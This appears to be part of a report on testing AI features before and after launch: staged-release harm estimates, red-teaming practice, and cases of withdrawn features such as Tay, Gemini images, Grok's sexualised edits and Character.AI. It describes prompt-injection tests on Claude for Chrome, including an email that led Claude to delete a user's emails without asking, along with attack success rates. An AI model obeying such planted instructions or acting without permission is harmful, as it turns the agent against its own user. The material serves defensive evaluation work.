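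After a launch, it can be hard to tell a rare failure from a gap in the review's scope, because both may surface on the first day. With a million uses a day, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses should first appear after about two and a half hours. The number of tries it took to find the failure is a better clue than how soon it appeared. If one person got a horrible picture while thousands used the feature normally, the company probably needs better monitoring. The company should examine what its reviewers tested if the first person who looked for trouble found it on all four tries.

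### Opening the feature to one user in a hundred

Staged release is the usual remedy for rare failures. Suppose the weather company gives the button to 1% of its users, who make 10,000 pictures a day instead of a million. The fault still occurs once in 100,000 pictures, so the harm per day is a hundred times smaller, but the mean wait for the first failure grows from a couple of hours to ten days.

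Many staged releases don't last that long. If the company watches the 1% group for a week and then opens the feature to everyone, it has about a 50% chance of missing the fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the company would need to wait 30 days, or 300,000 pictures. That is the same number needed before launch under the rule of three, but now real users supply the prompts and bear the risk.

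A failure of scope can occur much sooner in a small group. If one use in a thousand is an attempt to fake a disaster and the filter stops half of these attempts, 10,000 uses a day will produce about five fakes on the first day. The company may still not find out, because the people making the fakes have no reason to report them.

### Adding up the harm

A simple formula helps to compare these launches:

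The harm a feature does before it is removed equals the number of harmful uses per day, multiplied by the harm per use and by the number of days it takes to discover the problem, decide what to do and remove the feature. Total harm also includes the harm from copies that stay in circulation.

In the table below, the fault again occurs once in 100,000 uses, and the company takes one day to decide to remove the feature and then do so. The last column leaves out copies.

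| Launch | Failures that somebody reports | Mean discovery time | Harmful uses before removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All | 2.4 hours | 11 |
| 1% of users | All | 10 days | 1 |
| Everyone | 1 in 10 | 1 day | 20 |
| 1% of users | 1 in 10 | 100 days | 10 |

Staged release reduces the harm done while the company decides what to do about a reported fault. It doesn't reduce the harm done before the first report, because it takes the same number of uses, on average, for somebody to report the fault. If users report every failure, the smaller launch does about a tenth as much damage as a full launch. If they report one in ten, it does half as much, and the fault goes unnoticed for more than three months. A company that stages its releases therefore also needs an easy way for users to complain, and someone to read the complaints.

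The formula treats every harmful use as equally bad, which is unrealistic. A fake picture of a flooded bridge is more dangerous during a storm than on a dry afternoon. The number of harmful uses per day also changes, rising when a viral post alerts forgers to a weakness. An hour of decision time therefore allows more harm than an hour of discovery time.

The harm from copies is the hardest part to estimate. Google defended the Earth button by saying that the pictures carried watermarks and stayed out of the main map, which implies that copies would do little harm. Jake Godin of Bellingcat was less hopeful, telling NPR that "misinformation travels further and faster than any sort of correction." The critic on X whom Axios quoted thought the damage to satellite pictures in general was "immediate". If so, even a very fast withdrawal would have come too late. If copies do most of the harm, turning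 the feature off quickly helps mainly by limiting how many copies people make.

### The case for releasing early in order to learn

OpenAI is the best-known advocate of accepting some harm of this kind. Its approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release gradually more capable systems and learn from how people use each one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, argues that if AI improves step by step, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." The company learns about misuse, society gets time to adapt, and people get the benefits sooner.

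"No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A rare failure may not occur in a limited number of tests, and testers may not think to look for some kinds of misuse. After two years of letting outside developers use its language models, OpenAI wrote in 2022 that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". But these limits don't mean that a company had to release a particular feature to learn about a particular problem. Forgers had already altered Google Earth images during the Iran war, and five prompts would have shown that the button made this easier.

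The approach also depends on the lessons from one release applying to the next. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Fortune (2025) that it works best when a company releases very often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always be so similar. Later work by Williams and colleagues partly addresses this doubt. Conversations with GPT-5.2 were a good guide to the situations that would come up with GPT-5.4, and most of the large forecasting errors came from imperfections in the simulation rather than from the use of older conversations. They caution that this may not hold when a model gains a very different ability. The approach is also hard to apply to features, since adding an image generator to a map is a big change for the map's users even if the model is months old.

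The harm done while the company learns must also be small. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected in the same article that gradual rollouts can expose the public to dangerous behaviour before the company has fully dealt with it. An opinion piece in The Hill imagines a drug company selling a medicine with known safety problems so that people can get a feel for it, and says nobody would take this seriously.

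The comparison fits a launch like Google's, but it isn't an argument against all learning from use. Drug companies do try new medicines on people, starting with small groups of volunteers under close observation. In its 2026 statement, OpenAI recommends something similar, pairing tests with limited access, close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. But volunteers in a drug trial agree to take the risk, whereas someone who sees a forged picture of a bombed hospital hasn't, and may not even know that the feature exists.

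People who favour learning from use still disagree about how many users a company should start with. OpenAI's 2025 post attributes its decision to hold back GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, to an older and more fearful view of AI. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps, sharing what it learned at each one, and that the caution was justified at the time, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative*. Fortune noted that the post didn't mention staged deployment. Going by the figures in the table, releasing in steps is much safer, provided that somebody monitors complaints.

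OpenAI also wants to "give society time to adapt to changes". This makes sense for a chatbot, whose users can learn by experience that it makes things up. With satellite pictures, people would adapt by learning to distrust even genuine ones, and that distrust would be part of the damage.

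## What testing for misuse covers, and what it should cover

Misuse testing needs to cover the right harms, and the results that developers publish give some idea of which ones they test for. The most detailed results are for AI agents that work inside a web browser. These tests measure whether outsiders can turn the agent against its user, which is a different problem from misuse by the user.

### Testing a browser agent

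In August 2025 Anthropic offered 1,000 paying customers an extension that lets its model Claude click, type and fill in forms in the Chrome browser. The main danger was prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack that Microsoft's reviewers feared with Copilot Cowork. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one test, an email posing as a message from the user's employer told Claude to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking.

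Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before the team added safeguards. The rate fell to 11.2% after the team improved Claude's standing instructions, blocked financial and other high-risk sites, and began building classifiers to detect suspicious content. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, it fell from 35.7% to 0%. All these tests used a mode in which Claude rarely asks permission, so customers who kept the usual confirmations on had extra protection.

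Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". That seems right for a general release, since roughly one attack in nine would work. But Anthropic was running a small pilot, and it advised customers to keep Claude away from financial, legal and medical sites. The 0% deserves more suspicion because Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts. The 35.7% measured before the fixes would match 5 successes in 14 attempts, and if the set was that small, the true rate after the fixes could still have been as high as 19%.

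By the time Anthropic released the extension to all paying customers in 2026, its first set of test attacks had become too easy. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that none of them succeeded against Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic replaced them with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Without extra safeguards, 3.8% of the stronger attacks succeeded against Opus 5. With the safeguards on, none did, though 0.3% succeeded against another model, Claude Fable 5. If Anthropic had kept the old set, it would have reported 0% and had little reason to look further.

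Google and Microsoft have published less about their browser agents. Google starts with attacks that security researchers write and uses language models to produce variations, but its progress report gives no success rates. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* summarises the tests of Browse with Copilot, a feature of the Edge browser, but gives no counts comparable to Anthropic's. The team identified prompt-injection and privacy risks, tried realistic attacks, added several layers of safeguards and launched a preview.

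Misuse is harder to score than prompt injection. A tester can fairly easily check whether Claude followed an injected instruction to delete emails, but in a misuse case the user gets what they asked for, and the harm depends on what they do with it.

### Testing an image generator

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports an automated test of an image generator with all its filters on. The test used prompts designed to produce pictures that the company forbids. Two versions of the generator showed the user a forbidden picture in 1.09% and 1.41% of cases, compared with 1.64% for the previous release, but the differences were not statistically significant.

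OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts it used, but its percentages are all consistent with 39 extremism prompts and 282 political ones. Neither new version showed any extremist pictures, but if there were only 39 extremism prompts, the true rate could still be about 7%.

OpenAI warns in the card that the new model's realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of "real people, places or events". The results have separate rows for political, sexual and violent pictures, among others, but none for fake places, so readers can't tell how often the generator would add a bomb crater to a real street. The previous release had also added live web search, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). Search presumably helps the generator get a real place right, but the newer card has no separate results for pictures that use it.

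OpenAI cautions that its test rates don't represent everyday use, where most requests are harmless. But The Next Web reports that, by OpenAI's count, people create more than 3 billion images a week with its image products. If one request in 10,000 were as hostile as a test prompt, and 1.09% of those requests produced a forbidden picture, that would be about 3,300 forbidden pictures a week.

Stricter filters also refuse more acceptable requests. When OpenAI (2025) tested an earlier generator, GPT-4o image generation, in March 2025, filters alone let through 3.1% of unsafe requests and wrongly refused 10.1% of acceptable ones. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well cut the first figure to 2.5% but raised the second to 17%. A company that reports only the share of unsafe requests let through can always improve that figure by refusing more requests.

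Microsoft tested MAI-Image-2, which it launched in spring 2026, with a combination of automated tests and manual review. Reviewers looked at more than 2,000 generated images and found very few that might be harmful. Microsoft's example of a doubtful image is a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Deception wasn't among the key risks for this model either, so Microsoft would probably have counted a convincing fake of an intact military base as a success.

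The Google Earth button ran on Nano Banana 2, officially called Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) gives precise scores for picture quality. Human judges' comparisons put the model's visual quality at 1,129 points, plus or minus 6, against 929 for the original Nano Banana. On the usual scale for such comparisons, a 200-point lead means judges would prefer the newer model about three times in four. For safety, Google DeepMind lists red-teaming by specialists, checks by evaluators outside the development team and an ethics review, but gives no scores or counts. Its list of forbidden content includes hate speech, harassment and bad medical advice. The list doesn't mention deceptive pictures, but it may be incomplete.

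### What red teams choose to attack

Microsoft's red team has given the fullest public account of how it picks its targets. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. They recommend starting with a possible real-world harm and working backwards to how somebody could cause it. To find such harms, the team asks what the system can do and where people will use it, because the same language model is much riskier when it summarises patient records than when it helps with a short story.

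The team doesn't assume every user is hostile. In one operation, testers asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without specifying gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt and recorded by hand who appeared in them. In another, they posed as users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose.

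Some findings had little to do with AI. In a video-processing product, testers found an outdated software component that could have given an attacker access to internal systems. The product's developers updated it and cut it off from the network. The paper describes few other fixes. The red team only finds problems, and the product team fixes them. The paper also gives hardly any failure rates, so it is more useful as a guide to choosing tests than as evidence of how safe the products were.

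Google says its Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and agents. It doesn't publish what they found. In its 2025 answers to the G7 questionnaire, Google says that red-teaming looks for both known and unknown risks, while its other evaluations focus mainly on known ones. Its application tests check whether an application follows the policies that apply to it. Testing could therefore miss a harm that the policies don't mention and the red team doesn't think of.

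### Is red-teaming for show?

Prominent critics of red-teaming think it has become too vague to be reassuring. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six exercises, five by AI companies and one at the hacker convention DEF CON. The exercises differed in their goals, testers and methods, and had no common reporting standard. In some, testers with limited time kept returning to harms that were easy to produce and left harder ones untested. Only half of the published accounts included examples of harmful output, though one team released all 38,961 of its attacks. Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater".

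Friedler and colleagues studied the 2023 DEF CON event and concluded that red-teaming "cannot effectively assess and mitigate the harms" that AI causes once people use it in society (quoted in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026).

In partial reply, Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming from benchmarks, which run every model through the same questions so that people can compare the scores. Red-teaming takes more human effort, but it can discover kinds of harm that no benchmark measures yet. They agree that the field needs a clearer way to report methods and findings, but warn that a single framework is often too restrictive. Anthropic has likewise called red-teaming a "qualitative approach" that can lead to automated measurements. Feffer and colleagues also accept that companies may do effective work in private.

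These replies show why red-teaming is worth doing, but they don't help an outsider tell a serious exercise from one done for show. Google's 350 exercises may have prevented dozens of bad launches, or found the same few problems repeatedly. Even a short list of what Google changed as a result would be more informative than the count.

Feffer and colleagues propose a set of questions for planning a testing exercise. Companies would explain who is on the team, whether its resources match a real attacker's, how much risk is acceptable, and who must fix what the testers find. Their answers would make exercises easier to judge. The questions cover the product around the model, where the Google Earth problem lay, in less detail.

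### Testers find what their instructions describe

The question bank also includes a question about what instructions the testers received, and a later experiment suggests that this matters a great deal. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some testers got a single sentence of instructions, while others got more than 500 words. In one exercise, the instructions amounted to telling testers to make the AI behave badly.

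The researchers then took five real sets of instructions and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A version might mention "physical harm" at the vaguest level and a particular poison at the most specific. An automated attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and used them against five models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

The vaguest and the most specific instructions both produced more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions that included examples also did better, but those that defined the harm did worse. The same patterns appeared with a more advanced model as attacker and target. Human testers might respond differently, although all five original instructions came from exercises with people.

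A misuse test can have a high success rate and still cover few kinds of harm. A tester who gets 50 nude pictures will score better than one who gets a single believable picture of a bombed hospital, even if the hospital picture is the one that ends up in the news. The 2026 study concludes that testers' instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal, and that companies should publish those instructions with the results. If Google's testers were told to look for nudity and gore, they could have worked for months without asking for a picture of a nuclear plant in Iran.

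No public experiment seems to have given outside experts, in-house staff and automated attackers the same feature to see which find the most problems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that human skill varies widely and that a program can make far more attempts than a person. The closest result is from OpenAI's 2025 test, in which automated prompts gave similar figures to prompts from human red-teamers. That is encouraging for harms the company already knows about, but somebody has to think of a new kind of harm before anyone can test for it. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) wanted experts from different fields to write starting examples that automated tools could build on.

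### Ten questions to ask before launch

The cases and studies so far suggest ten questions for any AI feature that a company plans to offer to the public.

1. Could it hurt somebody even if every user is honest? Microsoft's secretary-and-boss test found a risk of this kind without any attacker.

2. Who would want to misuse it, and what would they ask for? An insurance fraudster might need one damaged roof, while a propagandist might need an air base. Microsoft's red team specifies whom it is imitating in each operation, which makes it harder to test only for the people who come to mind first.

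3. How much do people trust the product it will be part of? Google gave people's trust in Google Earth as a reason for withdrawing the button, so this belongs in the review before launch.

4. What will the output look like after someone copies it? Google Earth's warnings stayed on the screen of the person who made the picture. Testers should judge a cropped screenshot, because that is what other people will see.

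5. Do the refusals match the written rules? Google had rules against misleading content, but its filter accepted all four of van Ess's scenes. The test should also count harmless requests that the filter refuses, as OpenAI did in 2025.

6. Does the watermark survive ordinary sharing, and does the public checking tool find it? OpenAI marks pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5 with both SynthID and C2PA, but reports no survival test in its system card. The tool needs its own test, since BBC Verify got Gemini to call its own fakes real.

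7. How much faster or cheaper does the feature make the misuse? Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the practical aim of security as making an attack cost more than it is worth. A feature that replaces an afternoon of photo editing with one sentence works against that aim.

8. Did the people in the output agree to be there? Meta's Instagram function failed on this point without anybody misusing it. To find such objections, the company has to ask people outside its usual group of testers.

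9. Does it behave the same way in other languages and regions? Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that safety training in English carried over surprisingly well. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that this may not hold for languages with less training data. What counts as harmful also varies from place to place.

10. How have people already abused similar tools? Google says it uses incident reports and checks whether a known risk in one application has appeared in another. A check like this should have turned up the altered Google Earth image from the Iran war.

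Some of these questions overlap with the profile of generative AI risks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024. It has twelve categories, including "information integrity", which covers disinformation, and "human-AI configuration", which includes trusting a system too much. Other categories cover privacy, bias and abusive imagery. NIST also recommends measuring how reliable watermarks are. Unlike the ten questions, the profile includes environmental impact and copyright, which have little to do with misuse. But a team could work through all twelve categories without asking what people use this particular map for. The third and seventh questions are the most useful additions, because the answers depend on the host product and on the tools that forgers already have.

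In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework that separates evaluation into three layers: what a system can produce, what happens when people interact with it, and its effects on society. Feffer and colleagues discuss it as a structured alternative to red-teaming alone. Most of the published tests above belong to the first layer. The questions about trust and copied pictures belong to the second, which a company can test before launch with a few hundred volunteers. The third layer is much harder to test in advance, because a trial with volunteers can't show, for example, whether governments will start dismissing genuine satellite pictures as fakes.

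### A test plan for a map

Suppose a company wants to add an image generator to its satellite map. Users would type a change, such as a new park or a row of shops, and the model would redraw the view. The table gives a test for each of the ten questions. The pass marks are suggestions, and a company could reasonably choose stricter ones.

| Sample question | Pass mark | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
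| Could an honest user's picture of a planned park mislead a homebuyer? | No more than 5 in 100 viewers take it for the current view | Map users who haven't heard of the feature |
| Who would gain from a forged view, and what would they type? | The last two interviews add no new kind of misuser | Investigators who verify images, insurers' fraud examiners, election officials |
| Does the map's frame make a picture more believable? | Viewers believe it no more often than the same picture in a plain frame | 400 map users, 200 for each frame |
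| Can viewers tell a cropped screenshot from a genuine one? | They spot 95% of the fakes and wrongly doubt no more than 5% of the genuine pictures | Image investigators and ordinary users, scored separately |
| Does the filter follow the company's rules? | It refuses all of 300 forbidden requests and accepts 95% of 300 harmless ones | Investigators write the first set, teachers and planners the second |
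| Does the hidden mark survive a screenshot, a crop and an upload? | The public checker finds it in 95% of 200 pictures after each step, and in none of 200 genuine pictures | Engineers from outside the product team |
| How long does a convincing forgery take with the button and without it? | If the button saves more than half the time, a senior reviewer must approve the launch | Professional photo editors |
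| Would people who live or work in the places shown object? | The company answers every objection in writing before launch | Human rights groups, residents of conflict areas |
| Does the filter work in Arabic, Ukrainian and Hindi? | Each language passes the filter test separately | Native speakers who know the region |
| Could the button have produced earlier satellite fakes? | It can't make a usable copy of any of the last 20 known fakes | The fact-checkers who exposed them |

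The filter test uses 300 requests because, by the rule of three, 300 refusals in a row would put the failure rate below about 1% for requests like these. Automated tools could then produce thousands of variations of them. The screenshot test also scores viewers on genuine pictures, because they could otherwise pass by calling everything fake.

Google's button would almost certainly have failed the filter test, and probably the test with earlier fakes. A stricter filter might fix the first problem. Making every picture look like an architect's sketch would probably fix the second and help with the cropped-screenshot test, but the pictures would be less impressive at launch.

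The full plan might take a small team two or three weeks, which would be too long for a button that shortens emails. A team could start by answering the ten questions on paper, which takes perhaps an hour, and then run only the tests for questions with worrying answers. A satellite map would probably need most of the tests.

Outside testers may leak the feature, but Google already takes that risk with its trusted testers. The choice of testers matters because people who work with maps are likely to judge whether the tool is useful, whereas an investigator who verifies war pictures would try to fake one. Some journalists will refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement. The company can still describe a hypothetical tool to them and ask how they would expect people to use it, which reveals little and takes only a phone call.

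Even a good filter would accept some dangerous requests, such as AFP's request for a picture of a warehouse with vans outside. Of the tests in this plan, only those that show pictures to viewers would be likely to reveal that the resulting picture could pass for evidence of election fraud.

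## How quickly problems surface once a feature is public

When a released feature has a serious problem, users or reporters often find it within days. The table lists ten AI features that companies restricted or withdrew between 2016 and 2026. The last two columns show the number of days from launch to discovery and from discovery to the company's decision.

| Feature | Launch | First public demonstration | First company response | Restriction or withdrawal | Discovery time (days) | Decision time (days) |
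|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot | 23 Mar 2016 | 23 Mar | 24 Mar | 24 Mar | 0 | 1 |
| Galactica, Meta's science-writing demo | 15 Nov 2022 | 16 Nov | 17 Nov | 17 Nov | 1 | 1 |
| Bing's chatbot (Microsoft) | 7 Feb 2023 | 13 Feb | 15 Feb | 17 Feb | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini's images of people (Google) | 1 Feb 2024 | 20 Feb | 21 Feb | 22 Feb | 19 | 2 |
| News summaries on iPhones (Apple) | 28 Oct 2024 | 21 Nov | 6 Jan 2025 | 16 Jan 2025 | 24 | 56 |
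| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | 25 Apr 2025 | 27 Apr | 27 Apr | 28 Apr | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT's searchable shared chats (OpenAI) | 2025, exact date unclear | 30 Jul | 31 Jul | 31 Jul | Unknown | 1 |
| Grok's image editing on X (xAI) | 29 Dec 2025 | 31 Dec | 3 Jan 2026 | 9 Jan 2026 | 2 | 9 |
| Muse Image's use of Instagram accounts (Meta) | 7 Jul 2026 | 7 Jul | 10 Jul | 10 Jul | 0 | 3 |
| Google Earth's image button (Google) | 30 Jul 2026 | 30 Jul | 30 Jul | 31 Jul | 0 | 1 |

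The median discovery time is 2 days, based on the nine features with a known launch date, and the median decision time is 1.5 days, based on all ten. Leaving out the two cases from July 2026 changes neither median. But ten well-known cases are far too few to predict how long the next problem will take, and the range is wide. Apple took 56 days to act on a kind of problem that other companies dealt with in one or two.

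The dates are also approximate. A decision time of "1" means that the decision came on the next calendar day, which could be an hour or almost two days later. The first demonstration is the earliest well-known one, and somebody may have posted an earlier example. Bing's row begins with the launch in February 2023, although a user in India had received menacing replies during a test months earlier. Press reports differ even on simple cases. Stan (2026) writes in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that Meta's Instagram tool lasted a week, but The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026) dates the launch to 7 July, three days before Meta removed it.

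### From Tay to searchable chats

Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted on Twitter in the style of a teenager and picked up phrases from the people who talked to it. Users found that it would repeat whatever they told it to, and soon had it posting racist abuse and praise for Hitler. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch. Because all of Tay's replies were public, the people abusing it could see which tricks worked and copy them, and reporters could read the results without testing the chatbot themselves.

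Galactica was a language model trained on scientific papers, and Meta's public demo used it to write encyclopedia articles and research summaries. People got it to produce a confident history of bears in space. Scientists who tried it on their own subjects found false statements and invented references in fluent academic prose. A casual reader could easily have missed these errors, but Meta had built the demo for scientists, who started posting examples almost at once. Meta took down the demo and left the model available for researchers to download.

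The problem with Gemini's images of people took longer to become widely known. Google's chatbot tended to add racial diversity to pictures of people, even where this made no sense. When asked for a German soldier in 1943, it produced people of several races in Nazi-era uniforms. The mistake was obvious once someone had asked for a historical picture and posted the result. Google stopped the chatbot from making any pictures of people two days after the examples spread, and began restoring the feature six months later.

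OpenAI's searchable chats had a different kind of problem, because the feature worked as intended. ChatGPT users who shared a conversation by link could tick a box that let search engines list it. Fast Company reported on 30 July 2025 that a Google search turned up thousands of these conversations, some about very personal matters. OpenAI removed the option the next day, calling it a short-lived experiment that gave people too many chances to share things by accident. Anyone could have found the chats with the right search, but users had no reason to look for strangers' conversations.

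### Grok's image editing

The Grok case is unusual because outsiders measured its scale while it was happening. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI and has a public account on X, Musk's social network. A user can reply to someone's photo, tag Grok and ask for a change, and the new picture appears publicly in the thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that a user could make and post a sexual fake with one public reply tagging Grok. This used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photo of the victim, generating the picture in private and posting it somewhere.

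Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* dates the launch of the editing feature to 29 December 2025, but the problem began earlier. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, describes requests to undress people increasing throughout December. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind such images, cites a 404 Media report from May 2025 that Grok would remove women's clothes in public on X. If that report counts as the first demonstration, xAI's decision time was about eight months instead of nine days. The median for the ten features would still be 1.5 days, so it reveals little about the slowest cases.

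Use of Grok's image feature rose sharply after Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report for The New York Times that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many.

Three groups then estimated how many of the images were sexual. The first, AI Forensics, collected 20,000 images on 2 January without filtering for content. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) explains that a Google model classified what each image showed, and a manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. People in underwear, bikinis or similarly minimal clothing appeared in 53% of the images.

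The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days from 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI tool classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. The CCDH also found 101 sexualised images in the sample that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

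The New York Times used a much larger sample of 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out images of women, another classified those as sexual or not, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the images Grok posted, or 1.8 million over nine days, were sexualised images of women.

Sampling error had little effect on the CCDH's main estimate. For a share p in a random sample of n images, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.65 and n = 20,000, the margin is 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images either way on a total of 3 million. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on only 101 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

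Definitions affect these estimates far more than sampling error does. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH counted swimwear as sexualised and did not look at the requests, so its 3 million includes both edited photos of real people and pictures of people who don't exist. The CCDH also counted men, whom the Times left out. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, and 81% of 53% is 43%, which is close to the Times's 41%. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the dates and definitions differ, but it makes a large error in either estimate less likely. None of the three studies measured how many of the pictures showed a real person who had not consented.

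Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed Grok's posts for 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That would be about a third of the roughly 20,000 images an hour that Grok posted on average in the nine days after Musk's post, a somewhat lower share than in the other estimates. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports a far lower, earlier figure from Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection, which saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. Copyleaks called this conservative, and it covered only the images the company observed on the day the surge began.

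### What each restriction changed

X first limited image generation to paying users, on 8 January according to the Times and 9 January according to most other accounts. The number of images then fell considerably. AI Forensics found that verified users, who mostly pay for the status, had made 22% of the images before the change and made virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept making images at the same rate and few others subscribed, the total would have fallen by about 78%. But a paywall only reduces how many people can use a feature, and someone who wanted an image of a colleague undressed could still pay to make one.

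In a second restriction, X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing minimal clothing had already dropped from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January, so X had probably begun filtering before the announcement. Together, a 78% fall in volume and a fall in the share from 50% to 10% would have cut the number of such images by about 96%.

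The filter had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. X also failed to remove some pictures that were already public. Of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample, 29% were still accessible on 15 January, and some images stayed available at their direct addresses after X had removed the posts.

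Fontana and colleagues checked whether Grok was still producing sexualised pictures of real people a month later. From 19 February to 27 March they sampled its public replies at random times and collected about 2 million conversations, about 50,000 of which contained a generated image they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 cases in which a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and got one. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images. Excluding 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the photo, the share is 2.94%.

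The later study used a much narrower definition, so the difference between 65% and 3% does not show that the problem shrank. The 3% could also be somewhat low, because another 1,436 images had disappeared before the researchers could check them, possibly because X had removed the worst ones. If every missing image had been abusive, the share would be 5.8%.

A small group of users committed much of the remaining abuse. Of the 839 people who made these requests, 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases, and nine accounted for a fifth. Suspending a few accounts might have helped more than another round of filtering, at least until the same people opened new ones.

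### Who finds the problem, and what makes it quick

In all ten cases, people outside the company demonstrated the problem before the company announced it. Ordinary users did this for Tay, Bing, Gemini, the GPT-4o update and Meta's Instagram function. Specialists were important for Galactica and Google Earth, where knowing what real citations or satellite pictures look like helped. Journalists found ChatGPT's searchable chats and the first widely reported error in Apple's news summaries. Women shown in Grok's pictures were complaining on X while researchers were still counting the pictures.

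In these ten cases, the company either missed the problem or didn't act on it in time. That doesn't mean companies' own monitoring is useless, because a table like this one leaves out features whose faults the company noticed and quietly fixed before anyone demonstrated them in public.

Problems surface fastest when the output is public and easy to judge. The researchers could collect thousands of Grok's pictures from X and see what was wrong with them without help from xAI. Errors in Apple's summaries were harder to spot because each summary appeared on a single person's phone and looked fine unless the reader knew the story behind it. The first well-known error, posted by a ProPublica journalist, was a false report that Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant.

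Grok's separate app and website could make far more graphic pictures and videos than its account on X, but their output was private. Wired and AI Forensics reported this on 7 January, two days before X introduced the paywall. On 20 January, after X had introduced both restrictions, AI Forensics could still get sexualised images of people from Grok outside X. The more graphic output was restricted last, probably because fewer people had seen it, though governments were also putting more pressure on X than on the app.

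### The cases that take years

The table is biased towards quick discoveries. Suppose ten features launch on the same day, each with a serious fault. Users expose five of the faults within two days, and the other five take a year. Someone who compiles a table after a month will find only the first five and conclude that serious faults surface within two days. The table also includes only features that a company restricted or withdrew, so it omits those that kept running unchanged after a problem became known.

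Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, is a well-documented slow case. It opened to the public in September 2022. In October 2024 a mother in Florida, Megan Garcia, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. The company announced extra safety measures that week. In October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. By the measures used in the table, the discovery time was about 25 months and the decision time about 12.

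The lawsuit does not establish how far the chatbot contributed to the boy's death, and Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle this and similar cases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that in several widely reported suicides the person had confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages. A problem of this kind would take so long to surface because nobody else sees the conversation while it is going on, and no single message need look alarming. The company could look for warning signs across all its users' conversations, but outsiders usually learn of such a conversation only if the user or a relative makes it public.

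*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found the same bias in a collection of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Reports skewed towards sudden and shocking events, while harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produced a single event to report. Every account came from a third party, such as a journalist or a litigant, and never from the child.

### What incident databases count

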